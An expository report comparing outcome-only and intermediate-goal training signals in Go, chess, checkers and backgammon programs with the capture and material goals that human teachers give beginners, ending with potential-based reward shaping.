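# Win probability and intermediate goals in learning to play Go and chess

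## Winning, margin and the objectives a game program can be given

Go and chess are two-player board games with no chance or hidden information. For decades, the programs that played them relied on rules of thumb that their programmers knew as players. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, and AlphaZero, which did the same for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). At the end of each game, both programs learned only from the result, which was a win, a loss or, in chess and shogi, possibly a draw. This kind of training signal is an *outcome-only objective*.

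Unlike programs that learn only from the outcomes of games, people start with *intermediate goals*, which they aim at during a game because these usually help to win it. A beginner at Go tries to capture stones and surround territory, and a beginner at chess counts pieces. The outcome-only programs reached a superhuman level, judging by their wins over earlier champion programs, but two things they did puzzled people who knew the games. They gave points away for no visible reason when ahead, and they learned late at least one idea that human beginners meet almost at once. Understanding either behavior requires knowing the rules, especially the rule for who wins.

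### Counting a game of Go

Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a 19 by 19 grid. A stone never moves, but the opponent can capture it. A stone's *liberties* are the empty points next to it along the lines, not diagonally. A stone alone on the board has four liberties in the middle, three on the edge and two in the corner. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a string and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy string captures the whole string and takes it off the board.

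A string with one liberty left is in *atari* and can be captured on the next move. In a *ladder* (*shicho* in Japanese), the defender keeps extending a string in atari and the attacker keeps reducing it to one liberty, in a zigzag that can run across the whole board. The *ko* rule forbids a move that recreates an earlier position, so two players cannot take and retake the same stone forever.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The American Go Association's *Concise Rules of Go* (AGA, 1991) allows two ways of counting the score, after the players remove dead stones, which are those both agree could not escape capture. Under territory counting, a player counts the empty points surrounded only by their own stones and subtracts the stones they lost to the opponent (prisoners). Under area counting, a player counts those empty points plus their own living stones and ignores prisoners. The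 AGA rules make both methods give the same difference between the players' scores.

In Go, Black moves first, which is worth several points, so White receives compensation called *komi*. Komi is 7½ points under American Go Association rules and 6½ under Japanese rules, and the half point rules out draws.

Suppose a game of Go ends with 184 points of area for Black and 177 for White. With a komi of 7.5 points, White wins by half a point. If one of White's points had gone to Black, the count would be 185 to 176 and Black would win by a point and a half, so one intersection out of 361 can reverse the result. If Black had finished with 300 points, the win would count for no more than the win with 185. John Tromp's page *The game of Go* sets out a ten-line version of the rules that programmers often use. The last line makes the player with the higher score the winner, and no line gives any value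 to the size of the lead.

The winner of a Go game depends only on the sign of the *score margin*, which anyone can compute at the end. Captures matter only through their effect on this margin. Under area counting, a prisoner has no value of its own, and a capture helps by opening up points and saving friendly stones, so a player can capture twenty stones and still lose by half a point.

### Material in chess

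Unlike Go, chess does not decide the winner by counting points or remaining pieces. Under the laws of FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, a player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that the opponent has no legal move, or when the opponent resigns or runs out of time. If the player to move has no legal move and the king is *not* under attack, the game is a draw by stalemate, even if the other side is a queen ahead.

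Chess players still add up the values of their pieces during the game. The University of Vermont lecture notes *Heuristic (static) evaluation of chess* list the usual values as 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) calls the balance of material quite important for the outcome of a chess game and treats it as a heuristic, a rule of thumb that carries knowledge of the game. The heuristic can fail because chess, as Plaat also notes, has "sudden death", a checkmate that ends the game whatever the material, unlike Go.

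In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) wrote that chess has "no known simple and exact evaluating function", and proposed an approximate one. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, explains that an exact function would take only three values: 1 for a won position, 0 for a drawn one and −1 for a lost one. It would not record advantages such as being two pawns up.

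The choice of objective therefore differs between the two games. A Go program can play for wins or for points, which the rules use to determine the winner. In chess, the alternative to playing for the result is playing for a measure that people devised because it tends to correlate with the result.

### Learning from self-play

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out the training loop of AlphaGo Zero, which many later programs follow in outline. At its centre is a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes in a position: the stones on the board now, the stones on the board at each of the seven previous turns, and whose move it is. It gives out two things. One is a probability for every move; this report calls that part the *policy network*. The other is a single number *v* between −1 and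 +1 that estimates the result for the player to move, and that part is the *value network*. (The first AlphaGo had two separate networks. AlphaGo Zero has one with two outputs, and the names have stuck.) All parameters start at random, so the first games are nonsense. Then:

1. At each turn the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores promising lines of play more often than others and averages what it finds. One pass of the search is a *playout*. A playout walks forward from the current position, choosing at every step the move with the highest sum of two terms: the average value found behind that move so far, and a bonus that is large for moves with a high policy probability and few visits. When it reaches a new position, the value network evaluates it, and the program averages that number into every move along the path.
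2. After 1,600 playouts, about 0.4 seconds of work, the program turns the number of visits to each move into a set of probabilities, π, and picks its move from them. It plays both sides this way.
3. The game stops when both sides pass, when the search rates one side's chances so low that the program resigns, or after 722 moves.
4. The program works out who won. It labels every position of the game with a number *z*: +1 if the player to move there went on to win, −1 if that player lost.
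5. Training adjusts the parameters so that *v* comes closer to *z*, and the move probabilities **p** come closer to π.
6. Each new version of the network plays 400 games against the best version so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the job of generating games.

Step 5 amounts to making one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

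The first term is the squared error of the value. Since *z* is always +1 or −1, a network minimises this error over many similar positions by outputting their average result, which is 2*w* − 1 if the player to move wins a fraction *w* of the time. A value of 0.6 therefore means a *win probability* of 80%. The middle term is smallest when the policy network reproduces the search probabilities. The last term keeps the parameters θ small, which guards against memorising the training games.

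The training loop improves play because searching with the network usually finds better moves than the network alone. The policy network learns to copy the search, so the next search starts from better move suggestions, and the value network learns from the results of better games. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days on 4.9 million games. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

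The program uses the score only in step 4, where it counts the whole board to determine the winner. In self-play it counts by Tromp's rules, because they give a definite result for any final board, even one where human players would still have borders to settle. It then records who won and discards the margin. A game that ends in resignation has no count. The test in step 6 considers only wins, as does *Elo*, the rating scale researchers usually use to report strength, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Winning by half a point therefore affects a program's rating the same way as winning by fifty.

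The game result also provides little training signal. A game may last two hundred moves or more, and every position in it gets its label from the same result, however good or bad the moves around it were. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes the value network's training data as "only one noisy binary result per entire game". The policy network gets more feedback, since the search provides a new target at every move on which it runs in full.

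*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applies nearly the same method to chess. AlphaZero runs 800 playouts per move in training and drops the test in step 6, updating one network continually. The result *z* can also be 0, for a draw, and *v* estimates the expected result, which is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing and so not quite a win probability. A certain draw and a position that each side wins half the time both have a value of 0, so the program has no reason to prefer one to the other.

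### Three places for an intermediate goal

A designer can make a program take account of captures, material or territory through its *utility*, its *auxiliary targets* or its *input features*. KataGo, Wu's open-source Go program, does so through all three.

Utility is the quantity that the search tries to maximise. If only the outcome counts, it is the sign of the final margin, +1 or −1. For example, White may have two candidate moves near the end of a game. One wins by half a point for certain. The other wins by 20½ points nine times in ten and otherwise loses by 9½. With outcome-only utility, the safe move has an expected utility of 1 and the risky one 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the program chooses the safe move. If the utility is the margin itself, the safe move has an expected utility of 0.5 and the risky one 0.9 × 20.5 − 0.1 × 9.5 = 17.5, so the program chooses the risky move. The two programs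 can disagree even if both evaluate the position perfectly, because they maximise different utilities. KataGo uses a mixture of the two, which can favour either move depending on the weights.

The standard advice in the field is to leave intermediate goals out of the reward altogether. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, advises rewarding a chess program for winning and not for taking pieces or controlling the centre, since otherwise it may find a way to take pieces and lose the game. Reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". (Adding rewards along the way regardless, in the hope of faster learning, is called *reward shaping*.) The warning seems plainly right for material in chess. It is a bit less obvious for points in Go, since a player with a positive margin cannot lose,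 but the gambling program above shows that it still applies, because a higher average margin can go with fewer wins.

Traditional chess engines could not follow this advice. Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion that AlphaZero beat, could not search to the end of most games, so it stopped some moves ahead and maximised a weighted sum of features that people had designed, including material, mobility and king safety. The search therefore maximised intermediate goals directly, in place of a result that was too far ahead for it to reach.

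An auxiliary target is an extra quantity that the network learns to predict, with its own term in the loss. The clearest example in KataGo is a prediction of the opponent's next move, which Wu added to improve training and which the program never uses when choosing a move. Another is *ownership*, meaning which player will hold each point of the board at the end. To predict ownership, the network has to learn something about territory, and the final ownership of every point gives it far more information about each game than the single bit of who won. But if the search uses only the win probability, expecting to own the whole left side matters only as far as it changes the chance of winning.

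Features are the network's inputs. AlphaGo Zero's are the stones on the board, the board history and the colour to play. AlphaZero's for chess are a map of each type of piece and whatever else the rules require, such as castling rights and repetition counts. They do not include a material total, though the network could learn to compute one. KataGo's features also mark strings with one, two or three liberties and stones that a ladder would catch, so the network does not have to learn to read ladders out.

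If a network estimated win probability without error, removing its auxiliary targets and special features would not change which moves are best, because they are not part of the definition of "best". They affect how fast and how well a program learns to find those moves. Changing the utility would change the best moves even for this network, because the utility defines which moves are good.

In practice, a program's objective and the aids to its training are not fully separate. KataGo's estimate of the final score began as an aid to training, but the search also uses it to compute the part of the utility that rewards points. Changing the utility also changes the training data, because the program learns from its own games and a new utility leads it to play different moves and reach different positions.

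### Playing when ahead, and learning in order

How a trained program plays when ahead depends mostly on its utility function. If two moves are both certain to win, an objective based only on the outcome rates them equally, even if one keeps ten more points, and tiny errors in the value network may decide between them. This is why AlphaGo played the slack moves it became known for in 2016 and 2017, which gave up points that another move would have kept.

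The order in which a program acquires ideas during training is harder to explain, since all three places can affect it, and so can things that have nothing to do with goals. For example, human beginners learn ladders early, but Silver and colleagues reported with some surprise that AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in its training. A ladder can cross the whole board, while each convolutional layer in these networks combines a point only with its near neighbours, so information travels a short way per layer. That alone might delay ladders under any objective. In another respect AlphaGo Zero did resemble a human beginner, since after three hours of training it was capturing stones just as greedily, even though it received no reward for captures. Separating the causes requires snapshots of a program at many stages of its training and, ideally, two training runs that differ only in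 the objective.

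## The intermediate goals people use to learn Go and chess

Go teachers differ in the first goal they give beginners. Manuals for adults tend to start with territory, the goal closest to the score. The British Go Association's *Teaching Beginners* advises clubs to tell newcomers first that the purpose of the game is to surround territory, and then to show them how to capture a stone. Similarly, Cho Chikun (1997), who has held all seven major Japanese titles, opens *Go* with a complete game on a 9 by 9 board in which neither player captures anything and Black wins by 28 points to 27. The next chapters cover capture, eyes, ko and linking stones, and the sixth covers ladders.

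An *eye* is an empty point that a group completely surrounds. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it, and a stone played into either one would have no liberties. Go players call the question of which groups can make two eyes *life and death*. The ten-day course in *All About Go*, from the Japanese Go server Pandanet, teaches life and death on day five and ladders on day eight, so ladders are an early skill for people but not a first one. Pandanet's *Ladders* lesson ends by calling the ability to read ladders "proof of considerable improvement".

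People can learn ladders quickly because they do not have to work out each move separately. The attacker always chases from the side towards which the stone is escaping, so the sequence runs along one diagonal band. Cho Chikun teaches beginners to trace this band across the board by eye and look for the defender's stones on it, since one of those usually lets the fleeing stones escape. Programs trained only on game outcomes learned ladders at a much higher playing strength than people do.

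### The capture game

Many teachers reverse the order with children. Yasuda Yasutoshi, a Japanese professional, developed the *capture game*, also known as Atari Go, in which the first player to capture anything wins. The American Go Association's *Capture Game Teaching Method* describes one way to move from this to the full game. Children first play for a single capture on a 9 by 9 or even a 7 by 7 board. Next, a player must capture five or ten stones to win, and later, whoever captures the most wins. By this stage players have begun to surround territory without being asked. The teacher points out that when the only moves left are inside one's own territory, the players can simply count.

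In *A Trip with Yasuda Sensei*, Jean DeMaiffe, an American who toured Japanese schools with Yasuda, describes how his lessons began. Yasuda put one stone on a demonstration board and asked a child to surround it. The child usually used eight stones. Yasuda then asked who could do it with four, and several children tried the diagonals before finding the answer. Teams played for the first capture, and when a team escaped from danger, Yasuda showed them what would have happened without that move.

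The capture game leads players to surround territory because, in the usual version, they may not pass. If both sides wall off safe areas without a capture, they have to keep placing stones, eventually inside their own walls. The player with less room runs out of safe moves first and must then play a stone that the opponent can take. A child who cares only about capturing therefore has a reason to surround space.

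The British Go Association also recommends the capture game for younger children, because it gives them an objective they can understand and pursue. It then suggests an "antidote", the wall game, in which players extend connected walls and count the territory behind them.

### Material before mate in chess

The Steps Method is a Dutch chess course by Rob Brunia and Cor van Wijgerden that many schools and clubs in five European countries use. It postpones teaching checkmate "as long as possible", even though the real goal of chess is easier to explain than that of Go. In *Manual for Chess Trainers Step 1*, van Wijgerden (2004) admits that this sounds astonishing, but says it has worked in practice, provided children get enough time between lessons to play.

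The Delancey UK Schools' Chess Challenge's *Step 3 Extra* (2020) is a guide to one of the method's workbooks. It describes exercises that are almost entirely about winning material and recognising mating patterns, which it treats as the most essential skills for a player's early development. New In Chess' *Manual for Chess Trainers Step 4* covers the fourth of six steps. Its topics include attacks on the king, endgame strategy and the seventh rank, the row from which a rook can attack the enemy pawns and hem in the king.

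The usual piece values, from 9 for a queen down to 1 for a pawn, let a beginner judge an exchange by arithmetic. A player who takes a pawn with a knight and then loses the knight has given up 3 points for 1. A player who gives up a rook for a bishop has lost 2 points, and two rooks are worth slightly more than a queen. The king has no point value because checkmate ends the game. The values don't depend on where the pieces stand. A bishop stuck behind its own pawns still counts as 3, and the total is the same whether the king is safe or exposed. Pupils learn about king safety and active pieces later, as corrections to this count.

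### What a nearby goal gives a learner

In the *19x19 for Beginners Series*, on an online Go forum, the writer recalls learning alone against a program, GnuGo, and repeatedly losing by 30 to 50 points without understanding why. GnuGo reported the margin as well as the loser, so this learner had more information than AlphaGo Zero, but still could not tell which moves were bad.

In the capture game, by contrast, feedback arrives within a few moves. A player who loses a stone can see it leave the board, and the mistake was usually ignoring it when it had one liberty left. Small boards also speed up feedback. The American Go Association's *EZGo Overview* recommends starting on them because the games end quickly.

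Go players often tell beginners to lose their first fifty games as quickly as possible. *How should we teach go to new players?* (antti, 2020) calculates that this takes about twelve and a half hours, at fifteen minutes a game. Those games would be nearly useless to a beginner who learned only from results, because if every result is a loss, the results give no reason to prefer one move to another. Self-play avoids this problem because one side wins every game. Human beginners avoid it partly by playing each other, as the British Go Association recommends, and partly by learning from things other than the result.

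An intermediate goal also gives a beginner a reason for each move that can be stated in a sentence, such as "this stone has one liberty, so I extend it." A teacher can then correct the reason as well as the move. DeMaiffe heard children shout "Abunai!" ("Danger!") when their stones were in atari. Yasuda had never taught them the technical term, but they could recognize the danger and warn their teammates. Facebook AI (2019) contrasted people with ELF OpenGo, a program its researchers trained by AlphaZero's method. The program had no stronger player to point out its good and bad moves, whereas people, the researchers wrote, tend to focus on near-term, local rewards while still thinking ahead.

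That last remark is the researchers' impression, not a measurement of beginners. The teaching manuals are limited in a similar way, because they describe what experienced teachers do and none compares a class that began with capture against a class that began with territory. They are good evidence of the order in which people meet these ideas, but much weaker evidence that the order is the best one.

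### How the goals mislead

A player at antti's school Go club in Finland once complained that an older pupil had warped his whole Go career by teaching him that the purpose of the game was to capture stones. The complaint is extreme, but teachers know the problem. Pandanet's *Living with two eyes* warns that new players may become fascinated by capturing.

Greed hurts a player most when the capture fails. A player who starts a ladder without noticing an enemy stone in its path ends up with a string of attacking stones full of weak points. The escaping player can then often play a *double atari*, a move that threatens two captures at once, and the attacker can prevent only one.

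Trying to save every stone is just as harmful. If a ladder works, each attempt to run adds another stone to the loss. A better player leaves the stone and places a new one in the ladder's path, at a spot where it also serves another purpose. The opponent can remove the threat of escape by completing the capture, but the player then gets a second move in a row in the other area, which may be worth more than the lost stone.

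Aiming for territory can also mislead players. The introduction to a book on handicap games in the American Go Association's archive describes amateurs who add unnecessary moves and avoid fights from which they could easily profit. An unnecessary move inside one's own territory loses a point under territory counting. Early in the game, losing the turn matters more, because the opponent gets the next big point elsewhere.

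A chess player who judges moves only by counting material would reject some moves that lead to immediate checkmate. The *smothered mate* is the standard example. White gives up the queen, worth 9 points, for no material in return by placing it right next to the black king, where a rook has to take it. That rook now blocks the king's last free square, and a knight gives checkmate.

### How stronger players revise them

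Toshiro Kageyama, a Japanese professional, advised people who had just learned the rules of Go to capture and cut off enemy stones, to save and connect their own, and to concentrate on this alone for a while. Joelnelsonb started the forum discussion *A Complete Introduction to the Game of Go* with a draft beginners' guide that presented connecting and cutting as the fundamental strategy of the game. A player called EdLee quoted Kageyama's advice in the discussion, and objected that connecting and cutting were only training wheels, which many people had to unlearn. Joelnelsonb agreed that beginners soon see past rules of this kind, but still thought them worth teaching.

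Stronger players mostly keep these goals but attach conditions to them. Cho Chikun tells readers that capturing is not the main objective of Go but often helps achieve it, and that capturing a single key stone may be enough. A stone is key because of its position, for instance if it keeps two enemy groups apart. Players must also judge how much security to give up for speed when connecting their stones. Stones next to each other along a line cannot be separated, but stones with a gap between them spread faster.

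Part of the trouble with capturing as a goal lies in how far ahead the player looks. A small rule change that antti proposes makes this precise. Suppose that a player who passes must hand the opponent a stone as a prisoner, and that the winner is whoever holds more prisoners at the end. Let each player have *N* turns. If Black passes *p* times and loses *c* stones to capture, Black has *N* − *p* − *c* stones on the board, and White holds *p* + *c* prisoners. Black's stones on the board therefore equal *N* minus White's prisoners, and White's equal *N* minus Black's. It follows that

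Black's stones − White's stones = Black's prisoners − White's prisoners.

The player with more prisoners always has more stones on the board. Counting stones on the board is close to ordinary area counting, apart from komi and the two eyes that each living group must leave empty. "Capture more than your opponent" is therefore nearly the right goal for a whole game under this rule, but it fails when a player applies it to the next three moves.

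### Playing for the win

Strong human Go players estimate the score during the game and change their plans accordingly, rather than simply maximising their territory. They complicate the position when they are behind and simplify it when they are ahead, even if simplifying loses them points. Chess players also simplify when they have a lead in material. A player who is a rook up usually offers to exchange the other pieces, because each exchange leaves the extra rook on the board and removes a piece that might have attacked the king.

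Lee Changho, the South Korean who dominated professional Go in the 1990s, is the best-known example. In January 1989, aged 13, he beat his teacher Cho Hunhyun by half a point in a title match. Ryu, in *Lee Changho's Half-Point Games as the "Divine Calculator"*, describes the margin as a greater shock than the defeat itself. According to Go Magic's *Lee Changho*, he also won the deciding game of the following year's match by half a point, taking his first title from Cho. Over all their games, Lee won by half a point twenty times and Cho five times.

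Asia Economy's *The Half-Point Matches of Life* reports that Lee Changho won 73 games in 1995, ten of them by half a point. Lee Sedol, who later lost to AlphaGo, won 75 games in 2010, none of them by half a point. These figures cover only one year for each player, and an even game can end in a half-point win without anyone giving points away, so they alone do not prove that Lee Changho played for narrow wins. Cho Hunhyun's autobiography, as reported by Go Magic, is better evidence. Cho recalls that many players, himself included, were tempted to take risks for a landslide, while his pupil Lee Changho calculated the most secure route to a win and took it even if it won by only half a point. Ryu adds that once Lee Changho judged a game won, he would yield repeatedly, which encouraged his opponents, but they still lost.

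In a 2016 forum thread, *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, yamiyodare suggested that AlphaGo should learn to win by larger margins. Another player replied that there is nothing unusual about reducing uncertainty instead of maximising the margin, and that professionals may also do this when they think they are ahead. Bill Spight, a regular on the forum, pointed out that a player who lets the lead shrink may later make a mistake larger than the remaining lead.

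How many points a player should give up for safety therefore depends on how accurately they will play the rest of the game. Suppose Black leads by ten points with one dangerous fight unsettled, and can settle it safely by giving up seven. The remaining three-point lead is enough for a player who will lose at most two points to later mistakes, but not for one who often loses five. Lee could rely on half-point wins because he rarely miscounted.

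Strong human players also give away points when ahead, but less freely than the programs did, because they still treat points as insurance and usually want something in return. Spight thought many of the programs' moves when ahead did not look like safe play at all. People come to disregard the margin after long practice at capturing stones and counting points, whereas AlphaGo Zero's training disregarded it from the first game.

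## Points or wins as the training signal, 1959 to 2015

Strong Go players learn to disregard the margin of victory only after years of counting points. The first well-known program that learned a board game, a checkers (draughts) program by IBM's Arthur Samuel, could not make this change because Samuel fixed one intermediate goal that learning could not alter. He finished the program in 1955 and demonstrated it on television a year later.

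### A fixed value for pieces

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) listed the conditions a game must meet for a machine to learn it by his method. The game needs a definite final goal, which in checkers is to leave the opponent without a legal move. It also needs at least one intermediate goal that bears on the final one, and the programmer should know whether more of it is good or bad. Samuel used the number of pieces on each side as the intermediate goal.

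The program usually looked at least three moves ahead, and further where captures were pending. It then scored each position with a weighted sum of terms. Apart from a separate test for the end of the game, the most important term was the piece advantage, in which a king counted 1.5 times as much as an ordinary piece. Sixteen more terms came from a list of 38. Some of these resembled ideas that checkers experts use, and Samuel had found others more or less by accident. He thought of the smaller terms as steps towards the larger ones. A program that could search to the end of the game would only have to check whether it was still in the game. Because the program usually couldn't search that far, it looked for an extra piece and, if it found none, for a better position.

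The program learned by changing the weights of its sixteen terms and sometimes replacing a term with another from the list. After each move, it compared the score it had given the position one move earlier with the score it now obtained by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so the program shifted weight towards the terms that had been positive. If the new score was lower, it shifted weight the other way.

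This rule does not depend on who wins. An evaluation that gave every position the same score would agree perfectly with its own lookahead, and Samuel remarked in a footnote that the program might end up counting the squares on the checkerboard. The piece term prevented this because the learning procedure could not change it. Samuel regarded it as part of the definition of the task. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers and become better at giving pieces away with practice.

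Game results affected learning more coarsely. Samuel had two versions of the program play each other. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed during each game. When Alpha won, or was ahead when a game stopped early, Beta copied its weights. When Alpha had failed three times, the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero, to move it away from weights that had stopped improving.

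In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its weights were so unstable that at least 20 different terms ranked first at some point, but by the end of the series the program's opponents were describing it as a better-than-average player. Samuel then made the weight changes more cautious, and in a second series Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. He warned against comparing the two series strictly, because a programming error had stopped Beta from copying Alpha during part of the second.

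The strengths and weaknesses of Samuel's checkers program fit a learner that aims to win pieces. When it was ahead in pieces it usually won quickly, but after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner, which takes a long plan with no capture until the end. Samuel's explanation was that this kind of learning works best when the consequences of a move are not long delayed.

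A second learner, which stored positions with their scores, had trouble with the same endgame for a different reason. Two kings nearly always beat one, so every move led to a position stored as won, and the scores gave the program no basis for choosing the move that made progress. Samuel lowered the size of each score slightly for every move that it lay in the future, and the program then chose quick wins and slow losses. Several early attempts at learning had failed without this "sense of direction". AlphaGo's slack moves came from the same indifference between winning moves.

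Samuel later criticized his method. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he called the program's improvement more a triumph of "brute speed" than a sign of merit in the procedure. He now considered it a grievous mistake to have left out one of the ways people learn, which is from experts explaining the thinking behind their moves.

### Backgammon from the final result

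Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, removed the fixed intermediate goal. Backgammon is a race with dice, in which each player moves 15 pieces along a track and the first to take them all off the board wins. A piece that lands on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the far end. A player who wins before the opponent has taken off a single piece wins a *gammon*, which pays double. (A rare triple win also exists, and Tesauro left it out.)

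Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, described a neural network that chose the moves for both sides and learned from the results. The method, *temporal difference learning*, changes the network's weights *w* after each move:

$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here *Y*ₜ is the network's estimate of the outcome at step *t*, and α is a small number that sets the size of the change. The sum gives the direction to move the weights to raise the recent estimates, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the correction fades for earlier positions. If the estimate goes up after a move, the update raises the estimates for the positions that led there. At the end of the game, the actual result *z* replaces the next estimate.

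Samuel's rule also moved each score towards a later one, but it had no last step that used the result of the game. With that step, a network that rated all positions alike would be wrong at the end of every game, and the learner would have to correct it. The final result therefore keeps the network from rating all positions alike, as the piece term did in Samuel's checkers program.

For the full game, the result had four parts: a win or a gammon for White, and a win or a gammon for Black. If the network estimates their probabilities as *p*₁ to *p*₄ in that order, White's expected payoff is

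$$p_1+2p_2-p_3-2p_4$$

and the program picks the move with the best payoff for the side to move. Suppose one move wins 60% of the time and no game ends in a gammon. Its payoff is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A second move wins only 55% of the time, but 20 of those 55 are gammons, so its payoff is 0.35 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0.3. The program chooses the second move and wins less often. This is correct play, because backgammon players compete for the stake and the rules pay double for a gammon. In Go, the rules pay nothing extra for a large win.

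Self-play began with random weights and therefore random moves, and early games lasted hundreds or thousands of steps, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) reported that a network with 40 hidden units, given only the number of pieces at each location, still reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from experts' recorded games and used features he had designed by hand.

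Tesauro then created TD-Gammon by giving the self-taught network Neurogammon's features as additional inputs. These inputs were its only human knowledge, and it still learned from the final result alone. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.0, which also searched a little way ahead, lost 7 over 38 games. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. For about 30 years, experts had opened certain rolls by "slotting", a move that risks a hit, but nearly all of them switched to a different move after TD-Gammon's analysis.

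Despite this record, TD-Gammon's estimates of positions were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while good play often depends on much smaller differences. Tesauro explained that the moves available in a position lead to similar positions, so the network's errors about them are similar and largely cancel when the moves are compared. More accurate estimates did not always lead to better moves. In the 1992 experiments on the last phase of the game, the network's error in predicting the winner kept falling, but it picked the best move most often after some tens of thousands of games and less often after that.

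The order in which the network learned is the earliest evidence on how intermediate goals emerge from outcome-only training. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit enemy pieces, avoid leaving its own exposed and build *points*, places that two or more of its pieces hold together. A beginner would recognize all of these ideas, and the network had received no reward for any of them. Ideas that depend on context came after tens of thousands of games. For example, holding the 7 point is useful while other pieces still have to come home, but a liability once they have.

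Tesauro attributed this order to the network, because networks of this kind tend to learn first the ideas that a simple weighted sum of the inputs can express, such as "exposed pieces are bad". In backgammon, a program using only such ideas plays better than a typical human beginner. He guessed that they would be much less useful in chess and Go, where the value of a piece or a stone depends more on what stands around it, and that a program using only them might even play worse than a beginner.

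The dice also helped by taking the program into varied positions without a separate exploration method, and by making the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. In Go or chess, a position under perfect play is won, lost or drawn, and Tesauro expected these discrete outcomes to be harder to learn.

### A Go network that predicts every point

Nicol Schraudolph, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski, at the Salk Institute in San Diego, tried the method on Go. Their first network was a close copy of Tesauro's for a 9 by 9 board, except that it learned to predict the margin instead of the probability of winning. They reported in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* (1994) that it needed 659,000 games of self-play to narrowly beat Wally, a weak free program.

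They blamed part of this slowness on the training signal. A backgammon or checkers board is nearly empty at the end of a game, but a finished Go board is full of stones and territory that show what happened in each region. A single number for the margin discards that information, so they gave the next network one output for every point of the board. *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods* (Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, 2001) describes the reward. A point received +1 or −1 when a player captured a stone there, depending on who captured it, and again at the end of the game if it was one side's territory.

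The second network had fewer than 500 weights. After 3,000 games it could reliably beat Many Faces of Go, a commercial program, set to level 2 to 3 out of 20. This low setting essentially switched off the program's deep lookahead, which made the match fair in one respect, since the network looked only one move ahead.

The new target may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers had also changed the network's structure and training. The second network applied the same small patterns of weights all over the board, so that what it learned in one corner carried over to the others, and its best version practised against Wally and then Many Faces. In a cleaner comparison, a version that learned only by self-play narrowly surpassed Wally after 3,000 games, about 1/220 as many as the first network had needed. The difference in structure still confounds this comparison, and no run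 changed the target alone. Schraudolph and colleagues did write that, in their experience, the benefit of the richer signal far outweighed the restriction that λ had to be 0 in their learning method.

The network learned, without being told, that a stone uses up one point of its owner's territory and helps to secure the points nearby. This shows in the weights linking the stones on the board to the predicted fate of each point, which were negative in the centre and positive around it. The networks played the opening better than the later stages, where exact reading matters more.

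The 1994 program predicted which player would own each point at the end of the game and played directly for those points, with no separate estimate of who would win. KataGo brought back this prediction 25 years later under the name "ownership".

### Rewards that cancel

The first Salk network received its reward for captured stones at the moment of capture. Under territory counting, a prisoner is worth a point at the end of the game anyway, so the early reward did not distort the network's aim. For a program that plays only to win, a bonus for captures would add a second goal, which Sutton and Barto advise against.

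Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Let *s* be a position and *s′* the next one. A designer picks any function Φ, the *potential*, that gives each position a number, and pays an extra reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount, a factor of at most 1 that shrinks a reward for every step it lies in the future. The theorem states that the best way of playing with the extra reward is also the best way without it, whatever Φ the designer picks. It has a converse as well. Any other kind of added reward may make a worse way of playing optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the task.

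Take γ = 1, as game programs usually do, and let Φ be the number of stones Black has captured so far minus the number White has captured. The extra reward for a move is then the change in this count, and over a game of *T* moves the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every count in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Nobody has captured anything at the start, so Φ(*s*₀) = 0. The sum is therefore zero if Φ is also zero for a finished game, and the designer has to set it to zero, since the players will normally have taken some prisoners by then.

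Suppose Black captures 3 stones at move 41, White captures 5 at move 90 and Black captures 4 at move 151. The extra rewards to Black are +3, −5 and +4, and the potential, which is Black's lead in captures, stands at +2. When the game ends, the potential drops to zero and Black gets −2, so the extra rewards total 0 and only the reward for the win or loss remains. Without this last step, and with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, Black would get 1 for winning a game without captures and 4 for losing a game with five more prisoners than White.

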